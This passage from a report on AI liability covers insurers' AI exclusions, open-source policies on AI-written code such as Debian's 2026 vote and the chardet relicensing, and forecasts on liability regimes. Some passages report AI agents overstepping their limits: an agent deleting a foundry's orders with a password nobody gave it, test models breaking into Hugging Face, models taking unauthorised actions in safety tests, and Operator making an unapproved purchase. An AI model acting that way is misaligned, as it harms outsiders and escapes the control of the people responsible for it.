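Other insurers sell separate AI liability policies. PYMNTS lists Munich Re, Armilla, Corgi, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker, with limits from $2 million to $50 million and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. These prices suggest that some insurers think the risk to an ordinary adopter is modest, or at least that they can limit it. Losses above the policy limit stay with the adopter.

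Independent Agent reports that Testudo's policy covers financial losses that an AI system's negligent errors cause to outsiders, as well as injuries, property damage, defamation, copyright claims and leaks of private data. The distributor could use it against the foundry's claim. But Testudo planned to sell only to companies that use other firms' AI, and not to developers or to vendors that adapt a model to make their own product, which it expected to have technology insurance already. Testudo also avoids insuring firms whose single mistake could affect thousands of customers, though its own customers may all depend on the same few models.

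In August, Rosanes reported that no "admitted" insurer (one licensed by the state and backed by its guarantee fund) offered contractors a replacement. When ISO excluded cyber risks from general liability policies, separate cyber insurance was already on sale. A contractor who buys AI cover from a non-admitted insurer usually has no guarantee fund to turn to if that insurer fails. Such a failure is most likely after a loss that hits many of the insurer's customers at once.

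### Did adoption slow where cover disappeared?

Ride-hailing companies kept growing after car insurers refused to cover their drivers, and AI may be following the same path. Rosanes cites a survey of more than 1,000 contracting businesses in which 38 percent reported a measurable effect from AI in 2026, up from 17 percent in 2025, while insurers were filing exclusions for the policies that contractors buy. But the survey did not measure how many had lost cover, and a business can benefit more from a tool without using it more. Official figures for AI use in construction are also much lower, at 9.2 percent of firms in Canada and 13 percent in Britain.

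None of these figures shows whether adoption slowed where insurers withdrew cover. A study like Wen's comparison of threatened and unthreatened Linux projects could test this by checking whether AI use grew more slowly in states where many exclusions took effect early. Insurers file their exclusions state by state on different dates, and the Census Bureau publishes AI use by state every two weeks. Researchers would also need to know how many policies carried the exclusions, which is not in the filings, and to allow for the possibility that insurers file first in the states where businesses use AI most.

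It may also be too soon to see any effect. Most business policies last a year, so an exclusion approved in January does not reach some customers until they renew in December. They can respond only if they notice the new form among their renewal papers, and many will not find out until they make a claim.

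## Open-source projects and AI-written code

Open-source projects have had to decide whether to use AI-written code before courts have settled its copyright status. Most companies make this decision privately, but open-source volunteers debate it on public mailing lists and publish the rules they adopt. The projects also have less protection than companies, because AI suppliers offer copyright indemnities mainly to business customers.

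### Two copyright questions

A model trained on public code sometimes reproduces it. Suppose a volunteer asks an AI tool for a function that reads a certain file format. The tool returns one that another programmer released under the GPL, but leaves out the programmer's name and the licence. A project that publishes the function under different terms could infringe the programmer's copyright, even though nobody on the project had seen the original.

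The best-known lawsuit over AI coding tools has not settled whether a project is liable for publishing AI-written code that copies someone else's verbatim, because none of the remaining claims alleged ordinary copyright infringement. In 2022 a group of programmers sued GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, along with its owner Microsoft and OpenAI. They gave examples in which Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, had reproduced their code "essentially verbatim". Only three claims were left when the Ninth Circuit decided *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) on 16 September. Two were for breach of contract and were not part of the appeal. The third relied on a US law against removing copyright notices, and the judges rejected it because Copilot writes new works that never contained a notice. They declined to consider whether the companies had broken the same law during training, because the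 programmers had forfeited that argument.

Book authors have done better. AP (2026) reports that in July 2026 a judge approved a settlement in which Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, for training its chatbot Claude on pirated copies. Another judge had earlier found that training on copyrighted books was lawful but acquiring them from pirate websites was not. Anthropic bears this loss because the claim concerned how it obtained the books. A claim over copied output could also be brought against whoever distributes the copy.

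The second question is whether anyone owns what an AI tool writes. The US Copyright Office holds that copyright protects only human authorship. It concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not make the user of current tools the author of their output, though people can own the parts they write or creatively change. According to *Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite* (2026), the US Supreme Court left in place rulings that require a human author in March 2026. That case concerned a picture whose owner had named an AI system as its only author, so it did not settle how much editing a programmer must do to own AI-written code.

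The GPL binds people only because they need the copyright owner's permission, so it is weaker when nobody owns some of the code. If an AI tool wrote a 2,000-line module that nobody owns, a manufacturer could put the module in its routers and keep its changes secret. The lack of an owner does not expose the project to a lawsuit.

### Debian's debate in 2024

Debian is a free operating system that volunteers assemble mostly from programs written by outside projects. In May 2024 Tiago Bortoletto Vaz, one of the volunteers, suggested that Debian consider a policy on AI-generated contributions. Gentoo, another Linux-based system, had banned such contributions a few weeks earlier.

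Brockmeier (2024) recounts Debian's debate over AI contributions in *Debian dismisses AI-contributions policy*. Ansgar Burchardt called AI "just another tool" and pointed out that Debian does not ban Tor, software for anonymous browsing, although people can use it to infringe copyright. Charles Plessy called commercial AI systems "copyright laundering machines" and said he would probably vote to keep their output out of Debian's own code.

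Russ Allbery argued against a Debian ban on AI-written code. He said that nobody could enforce one and that Debian did not make rules about the tools people used on their own computers. He accepted that AI output might infringe copyright, but he thought a ban would make little difference because the same problem would reach Debian through upstream software. Debian should therefore "plan to be reactive". If someone reported that AI-generated code infringed a copyright, Debian could treat it like any other licensing violation. He hoped society would have settled some of the legal questions before Debian had to decide a specific case. He worried most that AI tools could produce a great deal of poor work very quickly.

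Vaz replied that a statement could educate people even if nobody could enforce it, much as a code of conduct does. He suspected that some people applying to become Debian developers were using AI, but he could not prove it. After about a week he concluded that the project was far from a consensus.

### What the projects decided

Since then, the major projects have adopted very different rules.

| Project | Rule for contributions | Exceptions and conditions |
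|---|---|---|
| Gentoo | Forbidden since April 2024 | Upstream software written with AI is allowed |
| NetBSD, a free operating system | Presumed to be "tainted" since May 2024 | The core team can approve code in writing |
| GCC, a widely used set of compilers | No "legally significant" AI-written contributions | Test cases are allowed, and so are minor changes that contributors label; review due by the start of 2027 |
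| Linux Foundation projects | Generally allowed | The tool's terms must fit the project's licence, and contributors need permission for other people's code in the output |
| Fedora, a Linux distribution | Allowed since 2025 | Contributors must disclose when a significant part comes unchanged from a tool |
| Debian | Neither endorsed nor prohibited since August 2026 | Contributors are responsible for what they submit, and disclosure is optional |

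Gentoo's *AI policy* (2024) gives copyright, quality and ethics as its reasons. Its copyright concerns are that AI-written material might infringe someone's rights and might weaken Gentoo's own. Gentoo still distrusted AI tools in 2026, when it began moving from GitHub to a rival host, Codeberg, and blamed "continued attempts to force Copilot usage", according to heise's *Too much Copilot*.

NetBSD's *Commit Guidelines* put AI output under an older rule that developers must check the origin and licence of any code they did not write, so the contributor has to persuade the core team that the code is safe. GCC's *AI Policy* sets its limit at legally significant changes, which in GNU projects usually means those of around 15 lines or more, because shorter changes seldom qualify for copyright.

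The Linux Foundation, which supports the Linux kernel and many other projects, relies on contributors to check that they have the right to submit AI-written code. The kernel accepts AI-assisted patches if a human signs them off and takes responsibility for them. A contributor can read a tool's terms of use, but cannot easily find out whether 40 lines of its output match any of the billions of lines the tool was trained on.

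### Debian votes

Debian returned to the subject in February 2026 with Lucas Nussbaum's draft *General Resolution on AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026). By August, developers had eight proposals to choose from, and roughly 400 of the 1,045 voted. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) records that "Responsible Use of Generative AI" beat each of the other options in the one-on-one comparisons Debian uses to decide votes.

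Nussbaum's proposal came closest to beating the winning text, losing by 203 votes to 148. It set conditions like the Linux Foundation's and asked contributors to disclose substantial AI use. A complete ban on AI-assisted contributions needed a three-to-one majority because it would have changed Debian's founding Social Contract. Only 144 voters preferred it to "None of the above", and 257 did not. A narrower proposal would have kept AI output out of Debian but let contributors use AI for research and analysis. It beat "None of the above" by 213 to 192 but lost to the winning text by 251 to 139.

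All the proposals to restrict AI left upstream software alone. The complete ban explicitly exempted it, and another proposal, to reject AI "as far as practical", conceded that many upstream projects disagreed. In the earlier discussion, a message on the Debian mailing list (2026) had warned about a stricter rule, under which software could be no freer than the model that helped write it. That rule would have excluded the Linux kernel and the Python interpreter. All sides had in effect accepted Allbery's point about upstream code, although he seconded three proposals, including the one to exclude AI output. Seconding a proposal puts it on the ballot and need not mean preferring it.

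The winning text takes no position on whether AI output infringes copyright or whether anyone can own it. It asks contributors to avoid material "whose legal status they cannot reasonably justify", a hard test to apply when courts have not decided the question. Slashdot's *Debian Decides* quotes the proposal's author as saying it was too early for a final decision and that Debian should revisit the matter in about two years.

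### Where the upstream argument holds

Allbery was right that abstaining would remove little of Debian's risk. Suppose Debian ships a billion lines of code, its own volunteers wrote 10 million of them, and a tenth of both the volunteers' code and the rest came from AI. A ban that every volunteer obeyed from the start would keep out 1 million of the 100 million AI-written lines. If a court then ruled that such code infringes copyright, Debian would still have 99 million lines to deal with. The ban would also not make that ruling less likely, because a court's view of AI output does not depend on how carefully one project behaves.

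The argument is weaker for a project that supplies others. Distributions such as Debian and Gentoo compile much of their software with GCC, so by refusing AI-written code, GCC reduces the risk for all of them. But its volunteers do all the work of writing that code by hand. If every upstream project considered only its own risk and workload, most would accept AI code, and distributors would then be right that refusing it themselves made no difference.

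The argument also shows only that abstaining achieves little, not that the loss would be small. Treating the risk as minor because everyone shares it would be discounting. Allbery did not go that far, since he accepted that infringement could become a real problem and proposed to deal with it later. His hope that society would settle the question first is closer to banks' expectation of a rescue, although he did not predict that the answer would favour Debian.

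Reacting to problems as they arise works well for isolated cases. If a programmer finds their function copied into one package, Debian can remove or rewrite it in an afternoon, and a programmer who gave the code away for free probably wants credit more than money. A ruling against AI output in general would take much more work to handle. If Debian accepted 40 AI-assisted changes a week for three years, it would have to replace 6,240 of them, which would take more than 12,000 hours at two hours each. It would also have to find them, and the resolution does not require contributors to label them. Nussbaum's proposal would have produced better records but caused some inconvenience now.

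Making contributors responsible for the code they submit does not remove the project's legal risk. A copyright owner can still sue anyone who distributes infringing code, and a volunteer could seldom repay the distributor's losses. But the rule may make contributors more careful.

### Quality or copyright?

Debian's permissive choice is typical of popular projects with AI policies. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) covers 281 policies. Of these, 245 come from the 2,000 most popular GitHub projects, measured by stars and excluding inactive projects and copies of other projects. The other 36 come from well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel. Among all 281 policies, 83.3 percent permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9 percent forbid it.

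These percentages describe only projects that have written a policy. The search found no policy in about 88 percent of the 2,000 projects, and less popular projects may behave differently. The search also relied on certain file names and keywords, so it could have missed rules published elsewhere. The researchers classified the policies by hand, and two of them agreed on 90 percent of classifications in a sample of 30. Zacchiroli also seconded Nussbaum's proposal at Debian, but the policies are public, so anyone can recheck them.

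An earlier study, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), found that 78 percent of 118 policies allowed AI use and 22 percent discouraged it. The difference between the two studies is weak evidence that projects are becoming more permissive, because the later sample was larger and the categories changed slightly.

Neither study counted how often projects cite copyright, but most rules appear to be about quality and reviewers' time. In the larger study, 67.3 percent of policies require a high level of human involvement, such as testing or understanding the code. Many let reviewers quickly close poor AI submissions or ban the people who send them. Immich, a photo-storage project, asks people not to send AI-generated code because correcting it takes too much back-and-forth. Mastodon, a social network, wants to protect "genuine human interaction".

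Copyright matters more in the restrictive rules of operating systems and basic tools. NetBSD's rule is entirely about the origin of code, GCC's depends on whether a contribution is legally significant, and both Gentoo's ban and the one Debian rejected list copyright first. These projects have dealt with licensing disputes for decades, and many other people redistribute their code. The maintainers of a small web tool have more reason to worry about an immediate flood of bad submissions than about a lawsuit.

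Projects also copy one another's policies. PostgREST, a database tool, forbids AI contributions in words that closely match Gentoo's. After the Debian vote, a member of F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps, proposed adopting Debian's text as an interim policy (F-Droid's *Interim Policy on Use of Generative AI*). Borrowing a policy saves time, but it makes many projects depend on one group's judgement about the law. It also means the number of projects with a given rule overstates how many have examined the legal question themselves.

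### The chardet rewrite

In March 2026 a dispute over chardet, a Python library that guesses a text file's character encoding, raised the question of how AI tools affect existing licences. Mark Pilgrim released chardet in 2006 under the LGPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it under the same licence. Dan Blanchard, who had maintained it for more than a decade, wanted to change the licence because the LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library. He rewrote it with Claude and released version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence, which lets people distribute modified versions without sharing the source code.

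Pilgrim objected that Blanchard knew the old code too well to claim a fresh start. The traditional way to copy a program's functions lawfully is a "clean room", in which one team describes what the program does and another team, which has never seen the code, writes a new program. Blanchard replied that a clean room is only a means of producing independent code. He had started from an empty folder and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL code, and a comparison tool found almost no similarity between the old code and the new.

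*The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that this settles the matter. Claude looked at LGPL-licensed source at one point, and its training data almost certainly included earlier versions of chardet. Low similarity is also weak evidence, because a translation into another programming language would look different and still derive from the original. But in a comment quoted by Willison (2026), Richard Fontana, a co-author of the LGPL's third version, saw no basis for requiring the new version to use the LGPL. As far as he knew, nobody had identified protected material from the old versions in the new one.

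Corbet expected the new licence to stand unless Pilgrim hired lawyers, which would be expensive and might not work. Others could then remove licences in the same way, weakening GPL enforcement, which works partly because publishing source code is usually cheaper than replacing it. Willison estimates that coding agents can now do a version of such a rewrite in hours, where teams of engineers once needed weeks or months. He finds the arguments on both sides credible and expects well-funded lawsuits once companies see people rewriting their commercial software.

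## How far the past cases resemble AI agents

The histories of file sharing, Linux, ride-hailing and the rest suggest an argument by analogy about AI agents:

1. In the past, people and firms adopted technologies while liability for them was unresolved.
2. They did so because certain conditions held, such as an immediate benefit and a low chance of being sued.
3. AI agents meet the same conditions.
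4. Companies will therefore adopt AI agents faster than courts and lawmakers settle who pays for the harm.

Companies already use AI agents, although courts have yet to decide how a deploying firm, a tool maker and a model developer should share a loss. The more interesting question is whether companies will also adopt riskier uses, such as letting agents make large payments or run machinery, before liability is settled. Past cases suggest they will, but a few differences between those cases and AI agents could make that prediction wrong.

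### What the past cases can support

People adopted file sharing, Linux, GPL software and ride-hailing before liability was settled. But suppliers withdrew from the medical implant market, investors abandoned digital music, and the companies expected to build nuclear power stations wanted a cap on liability first. Citing only the technologies that spread would therefore overstate how readily people adopt technologies before liability is settled.

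The difference is harder to explain. The table scores seven past cases on seven yes-or-no conditions, which can combine in 128 ways, so several explanations will fit. The scores are rough. For nuclear power, implants and digital music, they describe the companies that had to decide whether to build, supply or invest.

| Condition | File sharing | Linux under SCO's claim | GPL code in products | Ride-hailing | Nuclear power before the cap | Implant materials | Funding for digital music | AI agents |
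|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many small adopters | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Low chance of being singled out | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Immediate private benefit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Harm falls on outsiders | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Loss could strike many at once | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
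| An essential party could refuse | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Prospect of a lenient settlement | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Unclear |

The three stalled technologies have the same scores on every row, so the table cannot show which condition stopped them. Harm to outsiders is a poor predictor of whether a technology spreads, since it occurred both with technologies that spread and with those that stalled. The closest comparison is between Napster's users, who carried on, and its investors, who left, but even these two groups differed in several conditions.

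### How AI agents score

AI agents have many small adopters and some very large ones. In McKinsey's survey, large companies were well ahead of small ones in scaling agents. A plaintiff could collect a $5 million judgment from most companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, but not from a student who used Kazaa. Wealthy adopters have more reason to think about liability, and they can pay lawyers to advise them.

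Whether widespread adoption lowers each adopter's risk of being sued depends on the kind of harm. Record companies could bring only so many suits a year, so each file sharer's risk fell as more people shared music. Each accident, however, harms someone who then has a reason to sue. If one agent in 10,000 causes a lawsuit each year, 10,000 firms with one agent each can expect one lawsuit in total, and a million firms can expect 100. Each firm's risk stays at one in 10,000, so widespread adoption doesn't protect firms the way it protected file sharers.

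Operators are harder to hold liable if victims cannot tell whose agent harmed them. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in to its systems on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its own models were responsible, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. A less forthcoming operator might have stayed hidden. Copied code is also hard to trace, so agents resemble file sharing in this respect.

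Tim Wu argued that the makers of file-sharing software used its design to get around copyright law. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, draw on his argument to claim that AI companies can use encryption and synthetic data to similar effect. But their examples mostly concern the data that developers train on, so they offer little evidence about the firms that deploy agents.

A firm that lets an AI agent answer routine emails saves staff time that week, while a lawsuit may be years away. By contrast, a utility planning a reactor in the 1950s had to spend heavily for years before it sold any electricity.

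Some of the harm falls on outsiders, like the foundry whose orders the distributor's agent deleted, but some falls on the adopter. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission. OpenAI's built-in safeguard against such purchases failed.

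A user in that position may recover nothing, because American states treat shared fault differently. Suppose an agent wastes $10,000 and a court finds the user half to blame for giving it access to a bank card. By Haykel's count, 35 states would award the user $5,000, though 23 of them would award nothing if the user's share of the blame reached 51 percent. Ten states would award nothing at 50 percent, and four states and the District of Columbia would award nothing even at 1 percent. Adopters who know this have a selfish reason to be careful, which file sharers lacked.

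A court ruling or a fault in a widely used model could cause losses for many adopters at once. CSIS compares such a fault to the 2024 CrowdStrike failure, when a bad update from the security company crashed computers at firms around the world. Lawmakers can soften or delay a ruling, but they cannot postpone a technical fault. None of the earlier technologies that spread before liability was settled carried as much risk of a shared fault.

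Most AI agents depend on a handful of model developers, which could refuse to supply them. But those developers earn far more from agents than DuPont earned from implants, so they have less reason to withdraw. Insurers have already begun to refuse coverage. CSIS reports that Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents. The effect of these refusals depends on who insists on insurance. Uber's passengers never asked about its drivers' policies, but CSIS says business customers routinely turn away suppliers that cannot prove they are insured.

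It is unclear whether AI agents will be treated leniently, because the people with claims over them don't form a single group. Programmers who enforced the GPL wanted companies to keep using their code, but a person injured by an agent has no such interest. Some lawmakers do want to protect developers. Haykel describes the RISE Act, a 2025 bill in Congress that would give developers immunity for errors made when licensed professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish detailed documentation. The professionals would stay fully responsible, so adopters would pay a larger share of any damages.

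### More kinds of harm, and faster growth

Each past case mostly involved one kind of harm. File sharing infringed copyright, and the unresolved claims over ride-hailing were at first mainly about crashes. An AI agent can cause several kinds of harm, such as copying code, wasting money, breaking into a computer or damaging a machine. Losses from AI have ranged from a few hundred dollars for Air Canada's wrong answer about fares to $25 million for the engineering firm Arup, which criminals deceived with AI-generated likenesses of its executives. CSIS argues that such a wide range leaves insurers guessing at the average loss.

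Because agents can cause different kinds of harm, no single ruling can settle liability for all of them. A US Supreme Court decision on copyright would not settle liability for the distributor's deleted orders, and a new hacking law would not decide who pays for a bad purchase. Adopters may therefore see some risks resolved while others stay open for years.

Agents also spread quickly compared with the pace of courts. The share of Canadian businesses using AI systems that make decisions nearly quadrupled in a year. After four years, the programmers' lawsuit over GitHub's coding assistant has not resolved the main copyright question. Courts are sometimes faster. Harald Welte got an order against Sitecom about two weeks after his warning letter, but he had one defendant, an undisputed copy of his code and a licence that stated what Sitecom had to do.

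### Driverless taxis and a single operator

Driverless taxis show how AI liability works when one company operates every machine. Waymo's cars have no human driver, so there is no driver to blame and no driver's personal insurer that can refuse to pay.

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three Waymo cars had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101. Another had tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions near the construction site. The department imposed the ban by changing the company's permit, Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, and Waymo then stopped freeway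 rides in other states too. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

A lawsuit could not have done this, because nobody has a loss to claim for after a near miss. The regulator could act because it knew whom to address and controlled something the company needed. A software fault could still affect every car at once, but one company would bear the cost, and it cannot take reassurance from neighbours who have had no trouble. No agency issues permits to the thousands of firms that deploy AI agents, and each firm sees only its own accidents.

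The law is less clear when a human is supposed to supervise. Haykel notes that in crashes involving partly automated cars, courts and prosecutors repeatedly blamed the driver. In August 2025, a jury for the first time held Tesla liable for a crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, but the jury still took the driver's inattention into account. Haykel argues that this reasoning fits AI agents badly, because people buy them so they don't have to supervise them.

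British law assigns liability for a car's driving according to who or what controls the car. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a paper from the European think tank Interface, explains that when a car is driving itself, its occupant is not liable for how it drives. An insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from the manufacturer. Interface proposes a similar five-level scale for AI agents, with users mostly responsible at the lowest level and developers bearing more of the liability at the highest.

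It is hard to decide which level an agent is on, because a firm can give the same agent read-only access one day and the company's bank password the next. A car's self-driving mode, by contrast, is either on or off. The distributor's agent went beyond whatever level its owner had chosen by using a password that nobody had given it.

### Forecast: liability will slow careless developers

Houston law professor Gabriel Weil thinks liability can slow AI developers down if they have to insure against it. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes compulsory liability insurance for the most advanced developers. An insurer that underestimated the danger would lose money, so it would study each developer and charge more for risky or opaque practices. If the premium forced a company to slow down, Weil would regard the system as working. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil,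 2025) argues against waiting, in response to Kevin Frazier, a law scholar who considers it premature to apply existing liability law while norms around AI are still forming.

When Filan (2024) asked in the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* how anyone could sue after a catastrophe, Weil conceded that some harms are "practically non-compensable" and that no plausible insurance policy would cover a million deaths. An insurer facing such a claim would be unable to pay it, so the premium would hardly reflect the danger.

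His remedy is to punish near misses. Suppose a developer's practice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected cost of $1 billion. Suppose it also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a small accident that reveals the same weakness. If courts added $10 billion in punitive damages after the small accident, the developer's expected payment would also be $1 billion, and it would weigh the catastrophe correctly. For this to work, the court must estimate the odds of something that has never happened, and the developer must be able to pay $10 billion.

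The history of cyber insurance gives good reason to doubt that insurance would act as a brake. In a study that CSIS describes, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, required little security of their customers and paid their ransoms. Exposure to losses did not make those insurers effective inspectors. Weil accepts that insurance is not sufficient by itself. He would require customers to bear part of each loss and insurers to hold enough capital, but competing insurers would have more reason to resist these rules than any others.

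Liability also has to reach developers if it is to slow them down. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, says developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that cannot test or fix the model. Its model bill would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. But Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could hurt the people it protects, because the extra safety might not be worth the price if insuring them against injury became much more expensive. As Ramakrishnan argued, developers who fear lawsuits may also avoid learning about the dangers of their own models.

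### Forecast: courts will adapt one case at a time

Other writers expect judges to work out the rules without new statutes. In 2024 the policy writer Dean Ball proposed in Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* that courts extend the law of employers and their agents to AI agents. Users would be responsible for what their AI agents did unless an agent went far beyond its assigned task. If a user asked for a flight and the agent kidnapped an airline executive's son to get a ticket, someone else could be held responsible. Ball argued that nobody could design a complete set of rules in advance, but judges can draw on centuries of disputes about employees' misconduct.

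Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate, and that the resulting statutes often protect established companies and go out of date. When Mississippi made social networks verify their users' ages, the smaller network Bluesky stopped serving the state. Dickinson would rely instead on general rules about harm, fraud and contracts, which already cover future technologies.

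In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey give a reason to think judges can handle AI cases. A court can ask whether a company behaved reasonably, or whether a product's design was defective, without finding out how a model reached its decision. They think it is harder to choose between one uniform rule for AI and different rules for different settings.

Ball himself has become more sceptical. In a later exchange on Hyperdimensional, he called the general faith in negligence law "wishful thinking" and objected to leaving highly technical questions to "random judges and juries". Judges do adapt, but it can take them a generation. Ball noted in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that strict liability covered defective designs for several decades, until influential guidance in 1998 recommended something closer to negligence.

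The past cases suggest another objection, which is that judges make rules only when cases reach judgment. The Liu family's claim against Uber, the Free Software Foundation's against Cisco and the record companies' against Napster's investors were all settled. California's regulator and legislature, rather than the courts, closed the insurance gap in ride-hailing.

Step-by-step adaptation may also fail to cover the collective losses. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) thinks judges could move gradually towards making companies pay for the physical harm their AI causes, whether or not they were careless. He would not extend this to uninsurable risks that hit everyone at once, such as a market crash that ruins the clients of every AI financial adviser.

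### Forecast: risky work will adopt AI slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI adoption to take decades, and longest where mistakes do the most harm. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, draws on about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that failures in complex models are hard to spot. A tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests partly because its data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases.

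They add that organisations change slowly even when a tool works. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures because factories first had to reorganise around it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Ajeya Cotra, in Cotra and Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, sums up another part of the case, that developers have to wait for real-world failures to learn from and people may not want to be test subjects.

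If this is right, safety concerns will limit the most dangerous uses while courts settle liability, and the analogy with file sharing will apply mainly to low-stakes tasks. Some evidence supports this. Doctors in Yu and Talwalkar's interviews were wary of AI tools that journalists used freely, and the share of organisations letting agents change live systems without human review fell after the Hugging Face break-in. However, McKinsey's survey shows large companies scaling agents quickly, though it gives little information about how risky the tasks are.

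Slow adoption protects people only from harm that adopters cause. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is a normal technology and disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about its risks. Kapoor and Narayanan reply in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, conceding that attackers need not wait for organisations to change. They would strengthen society's defences rather than restrict what companies may release.

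Their essay holds that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. Evidence from testing is harder to reconcile with this view. OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face, so Hugging Face would have been no safer if every other company had adopted agents slowly. CSIS also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found models from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety tests.

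### Forecast: government will have to pay for the worst losses

CSIS predicts that American adoption "will undoubtedly slow" if insurers exclude AI from ordinary business policies, because many firms treat uninsurable activities as forbidden. It wants Congress to prepare a scheme modelled on nuclear power, in which the government would pay only after private insurance and then an industry fund had run out. CSIS cites an industry report that suggests about $500 million of private cover and a fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. Britain stepped in similarly in 1993, when IRA bombings drove insurers out of the market for terrorism cover. The CSIS report also recommends private certification of AI, which its sponsor, the non-profit Fathom, promotes.

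CSIS itself points out that the nuclear model fits AI imperfectly. The roughly 100 American reactors are at known sites, and one agency oversees them. Companies use AI models in millions of places, so the law would have to define in advance which failures count as a single catastrophe. The drug company Merck spent years in court over whether its insurers could classify a 2017 cyberattack as an act of war and refuse to pay about $1.4 billion.

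The fund would also have fewer contributors. If ten developers shared $20 billion, each would owe up to $2 billion after a disaster, compared with $158 million for each reactor. That might give them a strong reason to watch one another's safety, as Weil hopes a similar arrangement would. But some might be unable to pay that much.

Others doubt that a government backstop is needed. According to CSIS, Abraham and Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market will grow as it did for cyber risks. CSIS replies that if they are right, a backstop would cost nothing because it would never pay out. But a backstop can change behaviour before it pays out. In Farhi and Tirole's model, banks take more risk because they expect a rescue. Similarly, firms that knew the government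 would cover a shared AI disaster would have less reason to avoid relying on the same AI model as everyone else.
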